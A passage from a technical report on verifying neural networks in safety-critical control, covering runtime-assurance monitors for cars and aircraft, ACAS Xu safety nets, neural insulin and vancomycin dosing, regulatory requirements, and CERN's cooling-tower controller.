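Some of the detail is still missing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a working group reviewed a revised guidance document in September 2026, that an earlier draft covered the credibility of simulation and the contents of the safety case without adding new obligations, and that the forum plans a separate reference document on AI for June 2027. An amendment proposed in June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. A similar requirement would suit proofs. For the steering study, it would mean stating that the proof covers straight-line blends of simulator images at 20 miles per hour.

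In the United States, federal law requires cars to meet federal safety standards, but manufacturers certify this themselves, and no agency has to approve a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. At the working group's January session, the US representative said the country would publish the draft Global Technical Regulation for public comment. American manufacturers would have to follow it only if the United States wrote it into national rules.

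None of the studies described here reports that an authority accepted its proof as part of a vehicle approval. Ghalan and colleagues say that their certificates do not approve a vehicle for road use and could form only part of a safety case. They describe current practice as a cycle of testing and fixing, largely in simulation, and say that operators such as Waymo assemble the results into a safety case. Manufacturers rarely publish their full approval files, so one may contain an unpublished proof.

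Road testing alone cannot easily supply the missing evidence. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on motorways with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of testing to show statistically that an automated car does better. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving non-stop at 100 km/h would need seven and a half years to cover that distance, and a major software update during that time could make the earlier kilometres less relevant.

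## Monitors and fallback controllers around a network

Large networks and networks that take camera images are the hardest to verify. Runtime assurance avoids this difficulty by verifying the software around the network instead. A monitor checks the system as it runs and switches to a simpler, trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. One version of this design is called the Simplex architecture. Protective systems in industrial plants and dose limits in insulin pumps rely on a similar idea.

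### The switching condition

Let x be the current state and Δ the time until the next check. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the system could enter before the next check, whatever the network does within the machine's physical limits. The monitor lets the network act only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

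If this condition holds, the system will still be in R at the next check. If the condition fails at that check, the fallback controller takes over from a state it can handle. A system that starts in R therefore stays safe indefinitely, even if the network is badly trained. The proof has to establish that the fallback works from every state in R, that the computed reachable set includes every state the system could reach, and that the switch happens in time.

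In Teuber and colleagues' example, a car is closing on a slower car at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the network can also accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s² and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds, the gap can shrink by up to 5.25 metres before the next check. The car would then be closing at 11 m/s and need another 12.1 metres to brake. The monitor therefore has to brake at any gap below 17.35 metres. Checking every 0.1 seconds lowers this limit to about 11.4 metres, which lets the network keep control at smaller gaps.

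The monitor repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the state and how far off the estimate could be. If the measured gap can be wrong by a metre, the limit rises from 17.35 to 18.35 metres.
2. It computes the reachable set from every state that fits the measurement and compares it with R.
3. If the whole set lies in R, the network's command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
4. It returns control to the network once the condition holds again with some margin. Without a margin, control could change hands at every check.

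A monitor that receives the network's command before the command takes effect can intervene less often than one that must guard against every possible command. At a gap of 17 metres, the second monitor would override the network even if the network were already braking fully and needed no correction.

### A collision-avoidance network backed by its table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, replaced most of the ACAS Xu table with networks and kept the original table wherever they could not prove that the two agree. They did the checking in advance:

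1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. Use verifiers to find out whether the network could give any other advisory somewhere in the box. DeepPoly, which is fast but incomplete, took about 15 minutes for each set of networks. Reluplex and another complete verifier, Planet, then spent two to three days on the boxes it left undecided.
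4. Store the boxes that fail, along with their part of the table, in a "safety net".

At each decision, a small program checks whether the current state is in a stored box. If it is, the table gives the advisory, and otherwise the network does. The switching rule tests for agreement with a table that authorities already recognise, rather than for recoverability. The rule doesn't prove that the aircraft avoid each other, and any fault in the table carries over to the combined system. The rule also depends on the networks' weights, so the boxes have to be checked again after retraining.

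In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a network that passes must give that advisory throughout the box. In the other boxes, the network may give any advisory that the table gives at a corner. For example, if the corners include weak left and strong right, the network may give either one anywhere in the box, even at a corner where the table gives the other.

Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports how much of the space several sets of networks could cover. With both aircraft's speeds fixed, the sets passed on 84–94% of 304,000 boxes, leaving 6–16% to the table. With variable speeds, the best set passed on 93.4% of about 36.8 million boxes after 29 days of computing, and another passed on 92.9% after three days.

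The full table takes up 4 GB, but published sizes for the hybrid differ. Damour and colleagues put the failed boxes at about 4 kB for their two new sets of networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites the same study for 39 to 162 kB for the boxes and 122 to 218 MB for the networks, while Pagetti gives 3 MB for the networks. Pagetti's figure best fits the networks' structure, since 45 networks with six layers of 50 units have about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB at four bytes each. Even at the largest published sizes, the hybrid would be about 18 times smaller than the table.

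The sizes for the failed boxes apply only to aircraft at the same height flying at 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues justify fixing the speeds by saying that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, which is not a proof for other speeds. With variable speeds, each box needs ten numbers to describe its limits. About 2.4 million boxes failed, so at four bytes per number their limits would take 97 MB, before adding any of the table's scores.

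*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in August 2026, provides the first open version of the design, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Its developers ran the networks on every grid point and stored each wrong answer. The last column of the table gives the size of a plain list that stores the advisory for each grid point in one byte.

| System | Inputs left to the table | Networks (MiB) | Stored corrections (MiB) | Total (MiB) | Plain list (MiB) |
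|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 0.35% | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 | 2.1 |
| VerticalCAS | 2.23% | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 | 34.8 |

The DLR team compares its totals with the 4 GiB of the full ACAS Xu table, but its simplified systems have far fewer states. The design rounds each real state to the nearest grid point and returns only an advisory, so the plain list would give the same answers in less memory. The team estimates that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS version to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list, although packing two advisories into each byte would halve the list too. The full ACAS Xu has on the order of 1.2 billion states for each combination that gets its own network. Compression might save memory there, but the DLR team has not demonstrated this.

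The guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas the method Damour and colleagues used covers everything between them. The DLR networks also learn only which advisory is best, not the scores that the real ACAS Xu needs for its weighted averages.

Both designs are research prototypes. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed a certification argument for the hybrid, which they stress reflects their own reading of a draft standard. The hardware evidence concerns the networks' speed. Pagetti reports that one ACAS Xu network took about 534,000 processor cycles on an Arm chip. For a simpler Arm chip, an analysis tool gave an upper limit of 6.1 million cycles, or about a tenth of a second at 60 MHz. ACAS Xu decides once a second, so the network would leave most of each second for other tasks.

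### Taxiing with a deliberately bad network

The obvious fallback for a taxiing aircraft is to stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built it on a Boeing taxiing platform. As in the TaxiNet proofs, a network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centre line from camera images, but here the safety argument does not depend on that estimate.

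Three conventional monitors calculate the sideways position separately:

- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocities and is normally the first choice.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centre line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

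One program selects the monitor with the highest confidence. A second program uses that monitor's estimate and the predicted stopping point to choose between normal speed, slowing down and halting. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when normal taxiing can resume after a temporary intervention.

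The slow command prevents some unnecessary stops on the runway. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s, pointing 10 degrees off course and braking at 1 m/s², needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways on the way. At half the speed, it drifts only 0.5 metres, so the monitor can wait longer for the network's estimate to improve.

To provoke failures, the team ran one network trained only on morning images at 4 p.m. and another trained only on afternoon images at noon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. This is good evidence that the design can handle a network that fails when the light changes. Cofer does not report how often the monitor intervened or any run on a real aircraft, so the demonstration counts as a research prototype.

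Boeing has since tested automatic taxiing on real equipment. Boeing (2025) describes its first tests as a step towards trials in a more realistic and complex airport environment. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that a Cessna Caravan demonstrated an experimental taxi system based on machine learning at NASA's Ames Research Center. That work was part of a project with the European regulator, EASA. These trials provide no evidence about the DARPA monitor.

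The DARPA team also applied runtime assurance to collision avoidance in flight, where an aircraft cannot stop. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a network and a conventional backup planner that each propose an avoidance route. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path along each route and the intruder's path, then selects a route that keeps the two aircraft apart. The scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. Cofer names the test aircraft and the intruder aircraft, which suggests real flights, but does not report the number of encounters or the separation distances.

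A separate analysis with the verifier Marabou shows why this network needed a backup. It confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at a distance of less than 2,750 metres, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### Checking a learned certificate during operation

In the taxiing demonstration, engineers could work out where the aircraft would stop. For more complicated machines, researchers sometimes train a second network to mark out a safe set. One such network is a barrier function B, which gives every state a number. B must be at least 0 in every starting state and below 0 in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least 0, it must also satisfy

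rate of change of B ≥ −α(B),

where α(0) = 0 and α increases with B. With α(B) = B, for example, B can fall by at most 2 per second when it is 2, and cannot fall at all when it reaches 0. The system therefore never crosses into the unsafe region. B is a certificate of safety, but only if it meets these conditions everywhere, which a verifier has to prove.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the neural certificate B only on states the system could soon reach. Their monitor computes the states reachable within a set period. If any of them is unsafe, it finds the nearby boundary where B = 0 and checks the certificate on the linear pieces of B around that boundary. If any piece fails the check, the monitor triggers the fallback.

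If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds' warning, each check has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result then guarantees that the certificate holds for the next h seconds. The extra 2ε is needed because a result can arrive up to ε seconds after the reading it is based on and has to remain valid for another ε seconds, until the next result. With ε = 0.1 and h = 5, each check covers 5.2 seconds.

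The monitor's test case was a simulated satellite approaching another one. An ordinary verifier could not determine within two hours whether one certificate, a network with eight layers of 16 units, was valid. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, against a limit of 100. But the theorem requires every check to finish within the limit, and the average does not show that they all did.

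On a certificate that the ordinary verifier had shown to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that a collision would follow. This work is also a research prototype.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The switching condition depends on an accurate estimate of x. In the car example, if the true gap is 14 metres but the monitor receives a reading of 20, it lets the network continue when the car should brake. If the reading comes from the perception network that the monitor is supposed to guard, a single error makes both the network and the monitor fail.

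The usual remedy is to give the monitor independent sensors, as the DARPA team did with GPS and inertial measurements. This helps greatly with errors that affect only the network. Suppose the network and the monitor's sensors each give a dangerously wrong position in one hour out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in one hour out of a million. But if 1% of the errors have a common cause, that cause alone makes both wrong in one hour out of 100,000, which is ten times as often. Glare could mislead both the taxiing network and the computer-vision monitor, because both use camera images. The inertial monitor avoids this problem, but its position estimate drifts. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the estimate off by 18 metres after a minute.

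Independent sensors are easier to find for some tasks than for others. GPS can give an aircraft's position on a runway, but it cannot detect a pedestrian. In 2020, Cofer questioned whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. The monitor for a camera system that has to recognise every obstacle might itself need a perception network.

**A safe recovery may not exist.** A car that comes round a bend and finds an obstacle 8 metres ahead is already outside R if it needs 10 metres to stop. In the air, no controller can guarantee escape from an intruder that is at least as manoeuvrable and is trying to collide. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe set. Stopping on a runway can also be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land there.

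**Frequent switching can remove the benefit of the network.** A cautious monitor switches to the fallback whenever it cannot rule out danger, so loose bounds on the reachable set or an uncertain position make it intervene more often. With the 20-second lookahead and the faulty certificate, the satellite's fallback would have taken over in 56% of runs. In those runs the system would still be safe if the fallback worked, but it would no longer be using the network.

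### ASTM F3269

The main industry standard for this design is ASTM International's F3269. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the standard covers methods for keeping an unmanned aircraft's flight within safe limits when its systems contain "complex functions". A neural network counts as a complex function. The paper, whose writers include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and DLR, discusses the standard's second revision.

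According to Cofer, the goal was a standard detailed enough that the FAA would accept monitors built to it as sufficient. Developers could then keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This would help neural networks greatly, since a proof that assumes nothing about the network remains valid after retraining, unlike a proof about the old weights.

The DARPA taxiing demonstration followed the principles of the 2017 version. According to Logan (2025) on the company's blog, the defence company Shield AI is working towards the 2021 version with Resilient Shield. This internal research project combines several monitors for the company's flight software, Hivemind. Both are development projects, not approvals. Agogino and colleagues also include runtime monitoring tools among their methods for supporting certification, but they leave open how much evidence is enough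 for a function of a given criticality.

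## Medical devices

An automated insulin delivery system doses insulin day and night, so a software error directly affects the body. It mainly serves people with type 1 diabetes, who cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages organs over years. Too much can lower glucose far enough to cause a coma or death within hours. The neural networks proposed for these systems are tiny compared with networks that process camera images, and verifiers can handle them easily, but modeling the patient is much harder.

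### How the insulin loop works

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, describe a system with two devices, a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and an algorithm that connects them. The loop has four steps:

1. The sensor measures glucose every five minutes.
2. The algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, based on recent readings and doses.
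3. It chooses a dose, which the pump delivers under the skin.
4. The insulin starts to act after 20 to 30 minutes, peaks after about 75 minutes and stays active for hours.

The algorithm therefore makes about 15 decisions before a dose reaches its full effect. If it ignored insulin that had not yet acted, it would keep adding more in response to the same high reading. The pump cannot remove insulin, and in 2020 no commercial system could deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so a user who has received too much insulin has to eat or drink sugar. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

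*Advancements in Insulin Pumps* lists three kinds of control algorithm. PID control responds to the current error, its past total and its rate of change. Model predictive control compares the predicted results of possible doses, and fuzzy logic applies expert rules. The clinical evidence for automated insulin delivery is strong. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomized trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range by about 12 percentage points. But these results provide little evidence about neural networks. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) surveyed existing systems and found none that used deep networks, because the networks are hard to interpret and a wrong prediction could kill.

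### Choosing doses with a prediction network

Model predictive control needs a model of the patient. One widely used set of equations has more than 40 parameters per person, and some of its quantities cannot be measured without radioactive tracers. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, trained small networks on glucose and insulin records instead. A network with 16 units in two hidden layers took three hours of history and predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead, with an average error of about 7 mg/dL, close to the sensor's error.

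They also trained networks to give a low and a high estimate. The controller looks for doses that keep the low estimate above 70 mg/dL and the high one below 210, with the average prediction as close as possible to the target. It gives each ReLU unit a binary variable for whether the unit is on, then passes the resulting constraints to a solver. Some verifiers encode networks in the same way but search for a counterexample rather than a good dose.

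The chosen dose meets the limits according to the networks' estimates, which may be wrong about the patient. In 2,580 simulations, glucose was in range 73.2% of the time on average, and the rate of hypoglycaemia (low glucose) was 2%. In some of these simulations, a second network trained on the same data stood in for the patient, so they could miss any fault that both networks had learned. The controller was a research prototype.

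Dutta and colleagues also found that networks predicting only five minutes ahead were accurate but useless, because they repeated the current reading. A network can therefore predict glucose well without having learned how insulin affects it.

### More insulin must not raise predicted glucose

With all other inputs equal, more insulin should never lead to a higher glucose prediction. This is a monotonicity property, and a network can easily learn the opposite from ordinary training data. People usually inject a large dose just before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose. If the network's inputs include the dose but not the meal, it may learn that insulin raises glucose. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* reports that models often make this mistake, and that mealtime doses are almost proportional to the carbohydrates eaten, which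 makes the two effects hard to separate.

A controller that relies on such a network could give more insulin when the patient needs less. Suppose it must keep predicted glucose at or above 70 mg/dL, the current prediction is 60, and the network predicts a rise of 250 mg/dL per unit of insulin. An extra 0.04 units would then appear to raise the prediction to 70.

Kushner and colleagues trained three networks on patient data from a clinical trial. Each takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past 30 minutes and predicts glucose an hour ahead. The first is an ordinary network with two layers of eight units. The second processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, and the third adds limits on the weights.

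To check monotonicity, they placed two copies of a network side by side. Both copies N receive the same inputs, except that one past insulin dose is larger by s in the second copy. For a glucose history g and insulin doses u, a solver looks for the largest possible value of

z = N(g, u with one dose raised by s) − N(g, u), where 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.1 units.

If z cannot be positive, extra insulin never raises the prediction. The search covered glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, with changes of at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose under test could be up to 5 units, while the other six doses stayed at or below 0.1 units.

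| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | Violated |
| Separate first layer | 47 | 62% | Violated, by up to about 25 mg/dL per 0.1 units |
| Separate first layer, limited weights | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| Assumes glucose will not change | 56 | 58% | Not tested |

Both networks without weight limits broke the rule, although their accuracy did not reveal this. The solver's first counterexamples involved unusual glucose patterns, so the team repeated the search with 10,800 glucose histories from real patients and let only the insulin vary. The worst violations were almost as large as before. In one history, glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Raising one earlier dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

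These results measure how bad a violation can be but don't show how often one would occur in use. The violations were larger at normal and low glucose than at high glucose. Only 6% of the training readings were low, while 48% were high. High readings also often lead to a correction dose without a meal, which gives the network clearer examples of insulin lowering glucose.

The third network is built to satisfy the rule. Insulin enters through weights that are zero or negative, and every later weight on its path to the output is zero or positive, so more insulin can only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. After each training step, the program resets any weight with the wrong sign to zero, which barely reduces accuracy. The guarantee covers every input, including those outside the range that the solver checked. It should also survive rounding, which can undermine other proofs, because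 rounding can make two different results equal but cannot reverse their order. This holds as long as the program uses standard rounding and always adds numbers in the same order.

But the property is too weak to rule out the last model in the table, which ignores insulin completely. A network that underestimates the effect of insulin would also pass, and it could be as dangerous as one that gets the direction wrong. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but the network predicts 25. To bring the patient from 220 to 120, a controller would give four units instead of two, which could take glucose down to 20. A useful specification would therefore also require a minimum effect, which varies from person to person.

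### A dosing proof with no time limit

A proof that a patient never receives too much of a drug also has to cover what happens between doses. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) applied formal verification to an insulin controller together with equations for the patient's body. The controller switches between preset delivery rates and contains no neural network.

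Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, proved a closed-loop property of a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood, along with the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. The body is modelled as a single container that absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and removes it at rate kₑ. A dose D in a volume V then produces the concentration

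C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

which rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. If c is the current concentration and C_safe the toxic limit, the network has to choose a dose whose peak is at most C_safe − c.

With kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour and a volume V of 50 litres, a dose D peaks after about 2.6 hours at 0.774·D/V. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the current concentration is 8 mg/L, the network may give at most 775 mg. When the next dose is due, all earlier doses are past their peaks, so their contribution can only fall. The same rule then keeps the total below the limit after that dose and every later one.

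The verifier Marabou checks the condition on the network, and the team used Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that this condition implies safety for unlimited time. The specification language Vehicle connects Marabou's result to the Rocq proof, but Rocq accepts that result without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. Teuber and colleagues divided their proofs about cars and aircraft into two parts in much the same way.

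The result is mathematically neat but a long way from a hospital:

- The proof depends on the patient's constants. If the volume in the example were really 40 litres, the 775 mg dose would push the concentration to 23 mg/L, above the limit.
- The model assumes that patients swallow the drug and absorb it. Doctors give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
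- The total in the theorem counts only doses chosen by the network, and leaves out whatever remains of any drug in the blood at the start. A similar argument could probably include it, since that amount only falls.
- The proof sets no minimum dose, so a network that gave almost nothing would pass while the infection went untreated.

Sirman and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. The network is a research prototype that demonstrates a method of proof.

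### A neural insulin controller tested on people

The University of Virginia tested a neural controller on patients, but the public accounts of its trial do not mention a formal proof. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, the network implemented the university's existing model predictive controller. As with ACAS Xu, the aim was to reproduce an established decision method with less computation.

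Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers, in random order, during supervised hotel stays. Each session lasted 20 hours, including an 18-hour experiment, and meals and activities were the same for both controllers. The equipment was a research insulin pump, a commercial glucose sensor and an experimental control platform. Every participant already used Control-IQ, an approved automated system based on the university's earlier work.

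Glucose was in range 86% of the time with the neural network and 87% with the original controller, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which could allow it to run on the pump. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology centre, called the study the first clinical trial of its kind.

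The difference of one percentage point amounts to about 11 minutes in 18 hours. But according to the registry record, the trial was too small to formally test whether the network was no worse than the original. The university calls the system safe, but a trial of this size can reveal only common harms. If a serious problem affected one user in ten during a session, there would still be a 21% chance that none of the 15 participants had it. The university also said the system needed more research before patients could use it.

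A later version, AIDANET, uses a much smaller network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, reports that the network takes up 11 kB instead of about 3,500 kB. When researchers compared its doses with the original algorithm's on past data, 99% differed by less than 0.0317 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the system chooses a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day.

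Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested AIDANET on six adults, who used it for one week in everyday life and their usual systems for another. The review of randomized trials reports that glucose was in range more of the time with AIDANET than with usual care, and below 70 mg/dL about 1.6% of the time. When users did not announce their meals, glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a 40-person home trial that started in September 2025, and UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* describes another for children. These are all trials on real equipment, and none is evidence of an approved product.

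The network is probably small enough for a proof. At four bytes per weight, 11 kB holds about 2,800 weights, far fewer than one ACAS Xu network has. A verifier might be able to prove, for example, that the network never doses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and falling. The comparison on past data showed no deviation below 70 mg/dL, but it covered only histories that had occurred.

Venugopalan and colleagues instead proved properties of the software around the network. Their system, GlucOS, is a form of runtime assurance that compares the network's doses with those of a simple controller, which reacts only to measured glucose and active insulin. The network's total dose over the past three hours may exceed the controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply the body needs between meals. If the network reaches that limit, GlucOS reduces the dose. The team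 proved the code for key functions correct. One dosing function takes 25 lines, while the equivalent in an established open-source system takes 1,192.

GlucOS also reached a trial on real equipment, with seven people using it in real life. Its limit on insulin dosing holds whatever the network does, so users can change or retrain the network. But the limit does not rule out hypoglycaemia. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour, the network could deliver 2.4 units more than needed. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that excess could cause a fall of 120 mg/dL, although the body's own glucose production would offset it over the next three hours. The design also assumes that the sensor's readings are genuine.

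### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies the dosing software in systems like Control-IQ as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", a category it created in 2019. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence for the intended users, study how people operate the device, and keep treatment safe if the connection to the pump or sensor fails. The rules do not require a mathematical proof about the algorithm.

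Kushner and colleagues explain that the FDA accepts a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a replacement for animal trials of new controllers. A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the patient, and Chen and colleagues used equations from the same family as the simulator's. A regulator would find a proof based on an accepted model easier to interpret than one based on a new model, but it would not replace trials on people.

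The word "verification" appears throughout medical-device files, usually in a different sense from the one in this report. In the FDA's guidance on software, it means objective evidence that the output of a development stage meets that stage's requirements, which engineers can provide through testing, code inspection and other analysis. A statement in a public clearance summary that "software verification" was completed therefore does not mean that anyone proved a property of a network for every input in a range. The summaries are also short, so a manufacturer could have a proof that its summary omits. Neither Kushner and colleagues nor Sirman and colleagues report submitting their proofs to a regulator.

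Regulators also have to deal with networks that change after approval. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 lets a manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. A monotonicity check would fit well into such a plan. The manufacturer could run the verifier after each retraining and reject any version that failed, or constrain the weights so that every version is monotonic. The FDA doesn't ask for either in the guidance. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, including its training data, its performance in different groups of patients and monitoring after release.

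The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and about three quarters of them were for radiology. For medical images and heart signals, the natural property to prove about a network is local robustness, which has the same limitations here as for traffic signs. For example, a proof that allows each value in a heart recording to vary by 0.01 millivolts does not cover the effect of the patient's breathing, which can shift the whole trace by a few tenths of a millivolt.

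In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, reviews the evidence before the device goes on sale. Manufacturers must supply a clinical evaluation and follow the state of the art in software development, including verification in the ordinary engineering sense. For AI in devices that need notified-body review, the EU's AI Act adds requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for these products, but the European Commission later proposed a delay. Neither law requires a formal proof, and nor do the FDA's rules, but a manufacturer could submit one as supporting evidence.

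## Industrial and energy control

Most industrial plants separate control from protection. A controller keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. It usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs one program in a loop. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and valves, shuts the plant down if a measurement passes a dangerous limit. Developers have mostly proposed neural networks for control or for advising operators. As long as the shutdown system works, a mistake by such a network is more likely to waste energy or stop production than to hurt someone.

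### Cooling towers at CERN

CERN uses cooling towers to remove heat from the Large Hadron Collider. The controller chooses between spraying the water with the fans on (ventilation), spraying it with the fans off (showering), and bypassing the towers. In ventilation mode it also sets the fan speed. A model predictive controller can run the towers with little energy, but it needs more memory and computation than a programmable logic controller (PLC) offers, so engineers trained a small neural network to imitate it.

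In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked a preliminary version of the network with four hidden layers of eight units each. This version takes three temperatures and returns a mode and a fan speed. They compared three tools: PLCverif, CERN's verifier for PLC programs, which here used the software verifier CBMC; Z3, a general-purpose solver; and nnenum, a neural network verifier.

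| Question | Result | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network select each mode? | Examples found | 82 min (average) | 8 min (average) | Under 1 s |
| Can the fan speed fall in each of four ranges? | Examples found | 103 min (average) | 29 min (average) | Under 1 s |
| In ventilation mode, does the fan speed stay between 60% and 100%? | Violated | 41 min | 17 min | Not possible |
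| Does ventilation mode continue if all temperatures rise? | Violated | 2 min | 12 min | Under 1 s |
| Are the mode scores never negative? | Proved | 11 s | Not possible | Not possible |
| Does the mode stay the same after a slight input change? | Violated | 59 min | 47 min | Not possible |

The engineers wanted to find an example for each of the first two questions, because a mode that the network never selects would suggest a design error. The network met only one of the four actual requirements, which was that mode scores are never negative. This requirement checks the program's arithmetic. The scores come from exponential functions, which are always positive, so a negative score would mean that a number had grown too large for its format.

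The fan-speed violation is a real fault, because the program also gave the forbidden speed when the team replayed a counterexample in Siemens's PLC simulator. The last violation was unavoidable, because any network that uses more than one mode must have temperatures at which a slight change switches the mode. A more useful requirement would forbid rapid switching back and forth, but that is a closed-loop property, which depends on how the water temperature responds. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left such properties to future work.

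nnenum was by far the fastest tool, but it could not read the PLC program. The team had to convert the network by hand, remove its final layer and split it into two networks, one for the mode and one for the fan speed. After the split, nnenum could no longer check requirements that involve both.

Exhaustive testing also worked for a controller this small. Limiting each temperature to one decimal place within a narrow range left 273,921 possible inputs, and testing them all took less than five minutes. At that resolution, the result is as conclusive as a proof. But the method does not scale. A fourth sensor with 100 possible readings would raise the time to eight hours, and a fifth to about a month.

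Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023), in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, stress that CERN had not deployed the network on the towers. Since 2020 the towers have used an optimised controller with a new strategy for running the fans, and CERN puts the saving at €400,000 a year.

Later work at CERN has moved towards networks that are harder to verify. In *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems*, Hovaldt Højrup (2026) trained several networks to imitate a predictive controller for heating and ventilation. The best was a transformer, a much more complicated design than the cooling-tower network. It ran about 460 times as fast as the original controller and chose the operating mode with an average accuracy of 94%. It also kept temperatures within their limits for a simulated week, though that week covered only one sequence of weather and demand.

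Bunijevac and Monteiro (2025), in *Neural network-based model predictive control for energy efficient HVAC systems*, use a network only to predict how the building will respond, and a conventional optimiser chooses the action. As with Dutta and colleagues' insulin controller, any limits the optimiser enforces are only as reliable as the predictions. Schofield (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*, describes deploying a predictive controller in one ventilation system and adds that classical controllers still dominate CERN's technical infrastructure.

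### A network that helps to align the accelerator

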